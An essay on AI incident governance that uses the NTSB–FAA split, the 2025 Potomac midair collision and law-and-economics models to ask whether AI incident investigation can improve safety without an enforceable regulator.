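# Can AI incident investigation work without enforceable safety regulation? Lessons from aviation and other safety-critical sectors

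## What accident investigators and safety regulators do

Accident investigators find out why an accident happened in order to prevent the next one. Safety regulators make and enforce rules on how people design and run dangerous systems. In United States aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates. The NTSB publishes its findings and asks others, mainly the FAA, to act on them, but it cannot order an airline to change anything. Aviation is an imperfect model for people who want something like the NTSB for artificial intelligence (AI), because most AI developers have no regulator like the FAA, or only a weak one.

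### One collision, two agencies

On January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. A year later, the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reported failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management at both the FAA and the Army. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, followed by the agency's failure to review its routes regularly and to act on earlier recommendations.

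Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that after a near miss in 2013 at the spot where the crash later happened, a working group recommended that the FAA remove or relocate the helicopter route, and the agency declined. On the night of the crash, the route left 75 feet of vertical clearance between helicopters and the jet's path.

On February 17, 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent 33 of its 50 safety recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army. The FAA runs air traffic control as well as regulating airlines, and some of the 33 concern its own work, such as retraining controllers and changing how it designs helicopter routes. In others, the NTSB asks the FAA to use its authority over everyone else. One of these, Recommendation A-26-31, concerns two systems: ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's own position, and ADS-B In, which shows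 pilots the aircraft around them. The NTSB wants the FAA to require ADS-B In on all aircraft in airspace where ADS-B Out is already compulsory.

The FAA responded in May. It promised to "initiate rulemaking" on the equipment but gave no date and said Congress might settle the matter first, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. The NTSB had been asking for an ADS-B In requirement since February 2008, and asked again in 2021 after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska. The FAA agreed that such systems improved safety but preferred voluntary adoption, and later told the NTSB that its existing requirements were adequate. Some airlines fitted the system to newer planes and many private pilots bought portable receivers, but neither aircraft in the collision over the Potomac had a full installation.

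NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy has said that the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had carried ADS-B In. That is good evidence for a rule requiring it, but the helicopter lacked a working transmitter even though a requirement for ADS-B Out, the broadcasting half of the system, already existed. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another* (2026) noted that the helicopter flew with its ADS-B Out switched off for security reasons, and that investigators found it would not have worked anyway.

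One practice the investigators criticised was relying on pilots to keep clear of other traffic by looking out for it. By the summer the FAA had suspended this practice for helicopters and planes in most controlled airspace, and it counted seven recommendations as fully addressed. But in July Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, complained that many of the serious gaps were no nearer to being closed. On December 7, 2026, nearly nineteen years after the NTSB first asked for such a requirement, congressional leaders announced a compromise bill to require the equipment on civilian and military aircraft in crowded airspace, with an exception for special high-security missions. They expected a vote within days.

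### The terms

An investigation body finds the causes of accidents and incidents in order to prevent future ones, and does not assign blame. Apart from an account of what happened, it mainly produces safety recommendations, in which it asks a named party to make a change that the party may refuse.

An operational rule is a binding requirement on how a system is designed, tested, run or staffed, such as the requirement that aircraft carry ADS-B Out. Enforceable safety regulation combines operational rules with an authority that can inspect, fine, order changes or stop operations. The authority matters as much as the rules because a rule that nobody checks is close to a recommendation.

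People often use "investigation" loosely for several activities that have other purposes:

- **Incident reporting** delivers an account of an event to someone who collects such accounts. It tells the collector that something happened, and perhaps what the reporter thinks went wrong, but nobody has yet established why.
- **An audit** compares an organisation with a standard, and needs no accident to set it off. After the Potomac collision the Transportation Department's inspector general agreed to audit the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic arm. That audit may well turn up useful things, but its job is not to explain the collision.
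- **A criminal inquiry** asks whether a particular person or company committed an offence. Those under suspicion have good reason to stay silent.
- **A damages suit** decides who pays. Here American law puts up a wall. Under the conference text of the Transportation Safety Act of 1974, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, no party may use any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a suit for damages arising from the accident. Claimants can still gather the facts for themselves, but the investigators are not writing the case for either side.

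### Four powers

The legal authority of accident investigators and safety regulators can be divided into four powers: to open an investigation, to compel evidence, to compel a reply to recommendations, and to compel change. Discussions of AI policy tend not to distinguish between them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has full power to open investigations and compel evidence, partial power to compel replies to its recommendations, and no power to compel change.

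Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, so it can act without an invitation from the airline or permission from the FAA.

The Board has strong powers to gather evidence. Under the U.S. Code, it can subpoena witnesses and documents. If someone disobeys, it can go to a federal court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt. The Board can also order government agencies and transport companies to answer written questions. Under *49 USC 1134*, its staff may enter the accident site and inspect any record, process, control or facility related to the investigation.

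The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The Secretary may adopt all, part or none of a recommendation but must give detailed reasons for any refusal, and the NTSB publishes the exchange. The same provision places no such duty on airlines, manufacturers or the Army. The NTSB's letter to the Army asked for a response within 90 days, and the Army replied, accepting at least the intent of seven of the eight recommendations.

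The power to compel change belongs to the regulator. The FAA can write rules that bind every airline and enforce them through the certificates required to fly commercially. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, a person can appeal financial penalties and the denial, amendment, suspension or revocation of a certificate. These appeals go to the NTSB, which can overturn the FAA's sanctions but cannot impose its own.

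The table compares the NTSB with a typical safety regulator and a private reviewer, meaning an outside organisation that a company asks to examine an event or product.

| Power | Air accident investigator (NTSB) | Safety regulator | Private reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | Yes | Yes, usually into whether a company obeyed the rules | Only at the company's invitation, or from public material |
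| Compel evidence | Yes, with the help of a court | Yes, from the companies it oversees | No; it sees what the company agrees to show |
| Compel a reply | Yes, from the Secretary of Transportation; not from companies in general | Yes, though it can often give an order instead | No, unless a contract provides for it |
| Compel change | No | Yes | No |

The NTSB and a private reviewer have very different access to evidence, although the first and last columns end in the same word. An airline can reject the NTSB's advice, but it cannot withhold maintenance records or keep investigators out of the hangar. A private reviewer can lose access as soon as its questions become unwelcome, and it may never learn what evidence it missed.

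Investigators can therefore have legal powers even where there is no safety regulation. A legislature could let an investigation body issue subpoenas, enter premises and require a published answer from every company it writes to, without passing any rules on how those companies build or run their products. It could also write detailed rules without giving anyone the job of finding out why those rules failed.

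### Why the investigator is a separate body

In the United States, the same department originally regulated aviation and investigated accidents. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, making and enforcing safety rules, and investigating accidents. The department was also supposed to promote the industry.

The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation* describes two crashes that exposed problems with how the Department of Commerce investigated air accidents. In 1931 an airliner lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing the football coach Knute Rockne. Public pressure then forced the department to stop keeping its accident findings secret. In 1935 another crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department's Bureau of Air Commerce put most of the blame on the airline, but Congress's own inquiry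 found problems with the Bureau's procedures and navigation aids. The inquiry concluded that the Bureau was reluctant to admit that its own rules might have contributed, and that it worked too closely with airlines and manufacturers to be objective.

The resulting principle is that whoever wrote the rules should not judge whether they failed. The Potomac report shows why this still matters. Its leading cause is a route that the FAA drew and then declined to move, and the FAA's own staff would be very unlikely to put that first. Separation also encourages candour, because a pilot or controller has less to fear from an interviewer who cannot take away a licence.

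In 1938 Congress created a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents free from pressure by industry or government. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt abolished it and moved its work to a new Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules. He made the best argument against separating investigation from rule-making in *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans*. The old board, he pointed out, had no power to make rules or suspend certificates, whereas the new one could bring about the "prompt translation of findings into corrective action". Pilots and airlines were unhappy. Time's *transport confession* reported that the airlines had flown 15 months without an accident under the old arrangement and had suffered four fatal ones since the change. A handful of crashes in one flying season could be bad luck, and the same reorganisation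 also moved the aviation regulator into the Commerce Department, so the crashes don't show that combining the two jobs made flying less safe. But there was no sign that it had quickly made flying safer.

Rule-making and accident investigation were separated again in stages. In 1958 rule-making went to the new Federal Aviation Agency, the forerunner of today's FAA, while the Civil Aeronautics Board kept accident investigation. The NTSB took over investigation on April 1, 1967. State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives* puts its first staff at 185 people, all from the old board. The NTSB was nominally part of the Department of Transportation until the Act of 1974 removed it entirely. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes the reasoning for this change, that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent"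 from any other agency.

Congress took that last step more on principle than in response to any scandal. President Ford's budget office told him, in a memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15223 Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1975), that the NTSB was only "nominally" part of the department and that nobody appeared to doubt its independence in investigations. The budget office and the department would have preferred to keep it there. They also strongly opposed a Senate plan to expand its powers, and Congress dropped some of the provisions they disliked, notably a formal role for the Board as an advocate for safety. The resulting agency had great freedom to say what went wrong but no authority to correct it. Roosevelt's objection has persisted, and the nineteen years of letters about ADS-B In illustrate it.

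### The question for AI

Many products from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now work as AI agents. These are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, so they can do damage without a person acting on their advice. To explain what an agent did, investigators need records of its actions, its permissions and the developer's internal decisions about safeguards. The companies involved hold most of this material, so the power to compel evidence matters at least as much in AI as it does in aviation.

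AI also has near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, like the one near Washington in 2013. Other dangerous industries collect them systematically. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, and no agreement on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near misses, but the definition of a serious incident in the European Union's AI Act covers mainly harm that has already occurred.

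Suppose an AI investigation body could open a case, obtain the logs and demand a public answer. If it found a developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer could still acknowledge the report and change nothing. Recipients sometimes refuse the NTSB's recommendations too, but the NTSB can address them to an agency able to bind the whole industry. If that agency stalls, the NTSB can turn to Congress, which is used to legislating on aviation. The question is whether investigation still makes a technology safer when no authority can compel the changes it recommends, and how far the powers to open cases, obtain logs and demand public answers can make up for that.

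## The argument that investigation needs a regulator behind it

The case against an AI investigation body with no regulator behind it has four premises:

1. An investigation produces findings and changes nothing by itself.
2. Some recommended changes cost the operator more than they save it, because other people bear much of the harm. The operator will not make those changes of its own accord.
3. Only enforceable rules can get such changes made across an industry.
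4. No authority can impose operational rules on AI developers.

Therefore investigation will do little for AI safety.

Several proposals for AI rest on the first three premises without stating them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that a US government agency investigate the root causes of the most serious AI incidents, with access to the developer's documents and the model itself. Developers would be legally required to carry out the agency's recommendations. One of Ortega's precedents is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which both investigates and regulates. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the commission started a fire safety research programme, but new rules did not follow until 1980, even though it had no other agency to persuade.

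*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, proposes keeping regulation and investigation separate, as aviation does. It argues that without separate operators, regulators and investigators, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The two proposals differ on who should investigate, but both include a regulator.

### Whether findings change anything by themselves

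The first premise is hard to dispute if taken literally, since a report cannot retrain a controller or change a model's permissions. But people act on what they learn from an investigation, sometimes before anyone has recommended anything. Trafa's *The transport authorities' handling of recommendations by the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority* (2014) found that some Swedish transport authorities valued the investigations more than the resulting recommendations. The officials also described excellent relations with the investigators, so their praise is weak evidence.

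The evidence for AI is less encouraging. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reported that only 5.8% of new incidents in the AI Incident Database had drawn a public response from developers or deployers since the database began seeking them. Companies may fix problems without saying so. To settle whether operators act voluntarily, someone would have to date the changes they made after an accident and count those not already recommended or required.

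### Why an operator refuses a worthwhile change

Whether an operator makes a change voluntarily depends largely on who pays for the accident. It will adopt the change when

s × Δp × H + r > c

Here H is the total harm an accident would cause, in money, and Δp is how much the change cuts the accident's yearly probability. The operator pays for a share s of the harm. The change also gives the operator a yearly gain r in reputation or reliability, and costs it c a year.

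Suppose an accident would do $2 billion of harm, and a change costing $20 million a year would cut its yearly probability from 5% to 2%. The change would prevent $60 million a year in expected harm, three times its cost. But if the operator pays for only 10% of the harm and gains nothing in reputation, it would save only $6 million a year and would refuse to make the change. It would agree if it had to pay for more than a third of the harm.

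The formula adapts a standard model from law and economics. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumed that a company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}

where p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, h is the harm, q is the chance that the victims sue, and y is the company's assets. The smaller of h and y appears because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Society would prefer the company to minimise x + p(x) × h. The two problems have the same answer only when a suit is certain and the company can pay in full. In every other case the company spends too little.

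If damages are the operator's only loss, its share, s, is q × min{H, y} divided by H. A company with $500 million in assets and a 40% chance of being sued over a $2 billion accident has a share of 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, as in the example. Even if a suit were certain, its share would be only 25%, below the one-third needed for it to act.

Shavell's two causes of underspending don't apply equally to all AI developers. The largest could pay a $2 billion judgment, so for them the more likely problem is that nobody sues or can prove where the harm came from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A small developer, or a large one facing a catastrophe, might be unable to pay. Shavell (2008) calls this the judgment-proof problem in *Liability for Accidents* and lists safety regulation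 among the remedies.

In the example, acting would cost the operator $14 million a year more than the operator would gain. A rule, a liability law or bad publicity could each close that gap, but each would change a different term in the calculation.

A rule adds a penalty for refusing. The expected yearly penalty, f, is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine or the lost business. The operator now adopts the change when s × Δp × H + r + f > c, so f must exceed $14 million. An authority that can stop operations can easily raise f above that level, but f is zero if nobody checks. A rule also binds competitors, so a company that complies does not lose customers to a cheaper rival that skipped the expense.

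**A liability law** raises s. Courts can hold developers responsible for more kinds of harm, or award more than the harm done to make up for cases that never reach court. As Shavell explains, if injurers pay in only one case out of four, damages of four times the harm restore the full incentive. A developer's assets still limit what it can pay.

**Bad publicity** raises r only if customers, staff or investors treat a company that made the change better than one that refused. Headlines that hurt the company either way give it no reason to make the change. An investigation body that wants to use publicity would therefore do better to publish refusals than to publicise the accident again.

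Investigators can also affect the decision directly by correcting the operator's estimate of Δp. An operator that pays for half the harm, and believes the change would cut the probability by only one point, expects to save $10 million and refuses. If investigators show that the true figure is three points, the expected saving rises to $30 million and the operator accepts. This is probably the main way in which investigation works without a regulator. It doesn't work when the operator pays for only 10% of the harm, because the change would then have to cut the yearly probability by more than ten points, and the probability in the example was only 5%.

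Companies may often bear more than 10% of the cost, because unsafe products lose them customers on top of any damages they pay. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one AI provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. Competition generally drove those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider could spend too little because it did not capture the full value of its safety work. The model covers everyday errors, such as unqualified legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes.

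Evidence from pollution also supports the second premise. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) found that companies' share prices fell after news of their violations, but that damage to reputation was on average too small to distinguish from zero. A polluter's neighbours are seldom its customers, just as someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image is seldom a customer of the company whose AI made it. A direct test of the premise would compare how often unregulated operators adopt expensive and cheap recommendations. Similar rates would count against the premise.

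### Whether only a rule will do

The word "only" makes the third premise vulnerable, and the best evidence against it comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers with large penalties. Johnson (2020) found in *Regulation by Shaming* that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve other employers' compliance as much as one press release did. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), violations at other workplaces within about three miles fell by 73%.

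OSHA's naming of employers does not show that publicity can replace a regulator, because inspectors had caught those employers breaking binding rules. Neighbouring employers improved safety only where unions were strong enough to put pressure on them.

Insurers can also act somewhat like a regulator, by charging a careless developer more or refusing to cover it. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) acknowledges that their reach depends on how far liability extends, because a developer has little need to insure against harm it will never pay for. Insurance and lawsuits influence an operator through the share of the harm it has to pay for, and publicity through its reputation. All three are therefore weakest when a harm would affect the operator little, which is also when it is most likely to refuse a safety recommendation.

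Rules also have weaknesses. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how much risk each company creates, so it sets one standard that is too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Using rules and liability together usually gave the best result. A companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), compares rules and liability on who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Frontier developers know far more about their models than any government does, which favours liability, but the difficulty of tracing AI harms and the size of the worst ones favour rules.

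A regulator may also decline to use its power, so having one does not guarantee change. In September 2026 the NTSB rated the FAA's answers to 11 of its 33 recommendations on the Potomac collision "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The best way to judge whether a regulator is necessary is to look at industries that went from voluntary measures to binding rules and compare how many operators made the same costly change before and after.

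### Whether anyone can make rules for AI developers

The fourth premise, as stated, is false in the European Union. Once authorities there establish a breach of the AI Act, they can have a model withdrawn, recalled or restricted, or fine its provider, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out. The EU's panel of independent scientific experts can raise an alert about a risky model but, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), cannot itself require action on its findings.

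The premise is closer to the truth in the United States. Three states make frontier developers report certain incidents, but their laws do not specify what investigation must follow, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. In October 2026 the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately, while federal agencies issued voluntary practices for investigating them, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The clearest evidence against the premise would be a single order requiring a developer to change how it tests or runs a model because of an incident investigation's findings.

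The absence of a regulator also need not be permanent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes incident reporting as a starting point for regulation that need not impose further requirements. Findings from investigations could later persuade a legislature to impose them.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow, because the second premise covers only some recommended changes. If the change in the example cost $2 million a year instead of $20 million, the operator would make it for the $6 million saving alone. So investigation does little for AI safety only if most of the achievable risk reduction comes from changes that are expensive for the developer and mainly benefit others. Nobody has measured whether this is the case for AI. A young industry probably still has many mistakes that are cheap to correct, but their number should shrink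 as developers correct them.

### What it means for an investigation to work

People who say that investigation "works" may mean that investigators found the cause, that the recipient accepted their recommendation, that the recipient made the recommended change, or that harm fell. An investigation can achieve any of the first three without achieving the next.

Even finding the cause involves judgment. Investigators can always ask what lay behind the last cause they found, so they have to decide where to stop. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, argue that this choice is partly arbitrary and depends on investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen. For example, investigators who look for broken parts tend to find them.

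Investigation bodies like to publish their acceptance rates, which are easy to calculate but also easy to inflate by asking for little. Patient Safety Learning's *What you find is not always what you fix* summarises interviews by Lundberg and colleagues with 22 accident investigators in Sweden, who described many influences that pull recommendations away from the causes they had found. A body worried about its record could ask mostly for warnings and reminders, some of which are useful. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* reports that the manufacturer De Havilland Canada answered one recommendation by telling operators that certain moisture seals were not approved for its aircraft. This probably cost the company very little, so we can't infer from it how the company would answer a request for an expensive redesign.

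Vague replies also inflate the acceptance rate. A lenient count could include the FAA's promise of rulemaking on ADS-B In, although in September the NTSB considered that the FAA had still not agreed to require the system. Some acceptances also cover changes the recipient had already planned. A developer that ordered a new logging system in March can accept a recommendation in June to install one without changing its plans. A better measure would count only burdensome changes that the recipient had not planned before the accident, and would check that the recipient had made them.

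A fall in accidents is hard to attribute to investigation. Richards and colleagues, citing Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, repeat the common view that shared accident databases deserve much of the credit for safer commercial flying. That may be true, but the same decades also brought jet engines, flight simulators, better weather forecasts and automatic collision warnings. Investigators recommended some of these improvements, and manufacturers would have made others anyway.

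Serious accidents are also rare, so it is hard to tell from a few years of records whether a safety change worked. In the worked example, the change cuts the yearly probability of an accident from 5% to 2% and is worth $60 million a year. But an operator has about a 60% chance of going ten years without an accident even if it doesn't make the change, compared with about 82% if it does, so a decade without accidents is weak evidence that the change worked.

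Regression to the mean can also make investigations look more effective than they are. Governments tend to order them after unusually bad years, and an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a better one whether or not anyone changes anything.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by comparing operators that made a change with similar ones that had not yet made it, or by counting near misses, which are more common than accidents. Johnson could attribute an effect to OSHA's press releases because OSHA issued them only for penalties above a cutoff, and cases just above and just below it were otherwise similar. AI has few such comparisons so far, and its incident counts depend heavily on who is looking for incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that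 improves its monitoring after an accident may well record more incidents the following year, even if its models are doing less harm.

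## How aviation turns accident findings into binding rules

Few industries back their accident investigators with a stronger regulator than aviation does, but the results still vary widely. The FAA has made some changes recommended by the NTSB mandatory within three days, taken 18 years over another, and refused others.

### From the crash to the recommendation

Federal regulations require an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately after an accident. The duty also covers some near misses, including certain cases in which pilots received an automatic instruction to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The operator must then preserve the wreckage, recorders and paperwork until investigators take charge of them. It may move wreckage only to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage.

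Investigators can still lose evidence because most US airliners carry a cockpit voice recorder that keeps only the last two hours of sound. In July 2017, an Airbus A320 approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were standing and descended to about 100 feet before climbing away. The NTSB lists this incident among those in which the recorder overwrote the cockpit audio before investigators could retrieve it.

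The NTSB relies on the industry for much of its technical knowledge. Under the party system, it invites organisations whose staff or products were involved in the accident, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to lend specialists to the inquiry. The FAA also takes part. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers. The specialists work in groups led by NTSB staff, and the Potomac inquiry had 13, as Francis reported in *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026). The parties help establish the facts and can submit their own conclusions, but the NTSB writes the analysis and decides the cause.

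The weakness of this system is that it relies on information from companies that often have a lot to lose from an investigation. On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit in wiring outside the tank. Air-conditioning units beneath the tank had been heating the fuel. Boeing, a party to the inquiry, had studied that heating in 1980 for the US Air Force, which flew a military version of the 747. The NTSB did not receive the study until 1999, almost three years into the inquiry. Boeing called the omission an oversight and said its military side had held the study.

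The NTSB could have subpoenaed the study if it had known to ask for it. The delay probably did limited damage, because investigators were able to identify the heating problem themselves by testing a similar aircraft, and they recommended changes to fuel tanks in December 1996. An investigator less able to run its own tests would depend more on the company's candour.

Once the investigators finish, Board members vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations at a public meeting. Many findings rule out a possible cause. The Potomac investigation, for example, ruled out a staff shortage as the reason a single controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. Homendy told senators in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that the tower had enough people on duty to split the job, but the supervisor had not chosen to do so. Hiring more controllers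 would not have corrected that decision.

### The reply and the grade

The NTSB grades the Secretary of Transportation's 90-day reply as acceptable or unacceptable. It keeps the recommendation open until the recipient has either finished acting on it or made clear that it won't act. The grades have no legal force, and the NTSB and the recipient can exchange letters for years.

Two midair collisions in the summer of 2015, in South Carolina and San Diego, killed seven people. The NTSB attributed both mainly to controllers' mistakes. It asked the FAA, and three companies that run control towers under federal contract, to teach the collisions as case studies. All three companies did so, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The FAA replied that it had already trained its controllers in "threat and error management", a general method for spotting risks, and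 did not intend to include the examples. In 2023 the NTSB closed its recommendation to the FAA and classified the agency's response as unacceptable. Two years later, NTSB investigators interviewed the controllers at the Washington tower and found that none of them recognised the term "threat and error management".

Three private companies made a change that the government's safety agency refused. But the change was cheap, and the companies had a reason to cooperate because they depended on the FAA for their contracts.

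If the FAA accepts a recommendation, it can make the change compulsory in several ways. It can rewrite the orders that its own controllers follow. It can also issue an airworthiness directive for an unsafe condition in a particular type of aircraft, engine or part, and nobody may then fly an affected aircraft without complying. In an emergency, it can issue the directive without first inviting public comment. A new rule for a whole class of aircraft or operators takes much longer, because the FAA normally has to publish a proposal, consider the comments and weigh the costs against the benefits. The White House also reviews the most significant rules.

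Three of the examples in the table, on recorders, charter companies and rudders, come from the NTSB's own archive of successful recommendations, so they are not a representative sample.

| Change the NTSB wanted | First asked | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open-door passenger flights with harnesses that are hard to release | 2018 | FAA ban | 3 days |
| Close part of the Potomac helicopter route at certain times | March 2025 | FAA removed that part from its charts | 3 days |
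| Cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound | 2018 | FAA rule in February 2026, for new aircraft only | 7–8 years |
| Safety management systems at charter companies | 2016 | FAA rule in 2024 | 7–8 years |
| Safer rudder standards for airliners | 2004 | FAA rule in November 2022 | 18 years |
| ADS-B In, which shows pilots nearby aircraft | 2008 | No FAA rule yet | Nearly 19 years so far |

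The FAA moved fastest when it could ban one risky kind of flight or change its own charts, and slowest when a rule would require design changes or equipment across much of the industry. The voice-recorder rule also leaves out aircraft already in service. The FAA had estimated that including them could affect about 13,500 airplanes.

Delays in adopting a safety rule can lead to deaths. A safety management system is a formal programme in which a company looks for hazards and checks whether its fixes work. In its reports on seven accidents that killed 39 people, the NTSB repeated its request for these systems at charter companies. Nobody can say how many of them an earlier rule would have saved, but most of the accidents were on the FAA's list of 35 charter accidents between 2015 and 2019 that such systems could have mitigated.

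### How often recommendations succeed

The NTSB issued nearly 9,000 recommendations on all forms of transport between 1967 and 1995. A former executive in its recommendations office reported that recipients had accepted and carried out more than 80% of them.

More recent figures for aviation look worse, or about the same, depending on the denominator. The NTSB issued 187 aviation recommendations from 2015 to 2019, 131 of them to the FAA alone. This is where they stood at the end of January 2025:

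| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Closed, with acceptable action | 80 |
| Closed, with unacceptable action | 29 |
| Closed for other reasons, such as a recipient that no longer existed | 9 |
| Open, with an acceptable response so far | 55 |
| Open, with an unacceptable response | 14 |

The success rate is 43% across all recommendations issued, but 73% across only those that the NTSB had closed with a verdict on the recipient's action. The second figure overstates the system's success because it leaves out recommendations that had already waited more than five years. Even the closed recommendations were slow: about a third took up to 2.6 years, another third took between 2.6 and 4.8 years, and the rest took longer.

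A content analysis completed in 2025 sorted the same 187 recommendations using categories from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. It also used software to score the tone of the letters between the NTSB and the recipients. About 57% of the recommendations concerned regulation, company policy, management or staffing. These, along with recommendations on training, were relatively more common among those with unacceptable outcomes. Recommendations to manufacturers mostly concerned equipment and procedures. Strongly negative language was about twice as common in letters about recommendations where the NTSB judged the response unacceptable.

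The pattern is weak evidence that recipients resist burdensome changes. One person did the coding without measuring its consistency, ran no statistical tests and did not estimate what any of the changes would cost. The FAA may also be slow to make rules simply because the process takes a long time.

Some safety improvements did not need a binding rule. Several Embraer jets had veered off runways because heavy chart binders that pilots had clipped above the steering control fell on it. The NTSB asked Embraer to warn operators, and Embraer did. After a missing lock ring led to a seaplane crash that killed ten people, De Havilland Canada changed a maintenance manual so that mechanics would replace the ring rather than decide whether to reuse it. Changes like these cost manufacturers very little, and they have good commercial reasons to prevent crashes.

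### International rules and the courts

Most countries follow a similar sequence because of Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, or where its operator is based, may send representatives. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents. Annex 13 recommends publishing a final report within 12 months where possible, as Wood noted in *NTSB Final Report* (2026). The NTSB voted on its Potomac findings two days before the 12-month mark and published the full report three weeks after the vote.

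A country that receives a recommendation from another country's investigators must tell them within 90 days what action it has taken or is considering, or why it will take none. ICAO cannot fine or overrule a country that ignores this requirement. Countries may also depart from the standards in Annex 13 if they notify ICAO of the difference.

A 2010 European Union regulation usefully goes further than US rules by requiring anyone who receives a safety recommendation, including airlines and manufacturers, to reply within 90 days. The reply must give a timetable for any action or reasons for taking none. Investigators then have 60 days to say whether they find the reply adequate, but the recipient can still refuse to act.

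The parties to an investigation also have some protection in court. US law bars the use of the NTSB's own report, including its analysis and probable cause, in damages suits. The ban does not cover factual reports by individual investigators, who may also testify about what they observed but not give opinions on the cause. The ban makes it less risky for a manufacturer to cooperate, but claimants' lawyers can still read the published conclusions and hire experts to reach the same ones from the facts.

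### The collision over the Potomac

The FAA charted the helicopter route involved in the 2025 collision because of an earlier NTSB recommendation. In the 1980s, an airliner abandoned its takeoff from the same Washington airport because a helicopter's path crossed its runway. The NTSB asked for a chart of helicopter routes, and the FAA published one in 1986. The routes had changed little by 2025.

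One of them, Route 4, ran beneath the approach to Runway 33. The FAA's own orders required it to review the chart every year, but it could not show the NTSB that it had done any reviews. After the near miss in 2013, controllers proposed moving the route. Investigators learned of this from participants, one of whom recalled hearing that the route had to stay for security or to keep the government running in an emergency. They found no written record of the proposal or any answer. In 2023, the FAA's charting office received a request to mark three collision "hotspots" on the chart, including the place where the aircraft would later collide. The office declined because, under its specifications, it used hotspots only for hazards on the ground.

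The FAA also had data on close calls. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The counts overstate the number of dangerous events because they include encounters in which the pilots could see each other and were keeping clear.

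Other data suggested less danger. Collision-avoidance systems in airliners instruct pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, and these instructions were less common around Washington (13.9 per 10,000 flights) than nationally (21.7). But the systems do not give such instructions close to the ground, which is where Route 4 met the approach to Runway 33. The airline and the pilots' and controllers' unions told investigators that their safety data had not revealed the danger. The collision was therefore harder to foresee from the statistics than the 15,214 encounters suggest. The controllers' proposals are a stronger reason to blame the FAA, because people who worked with the traffic every day had identified where the danger was.

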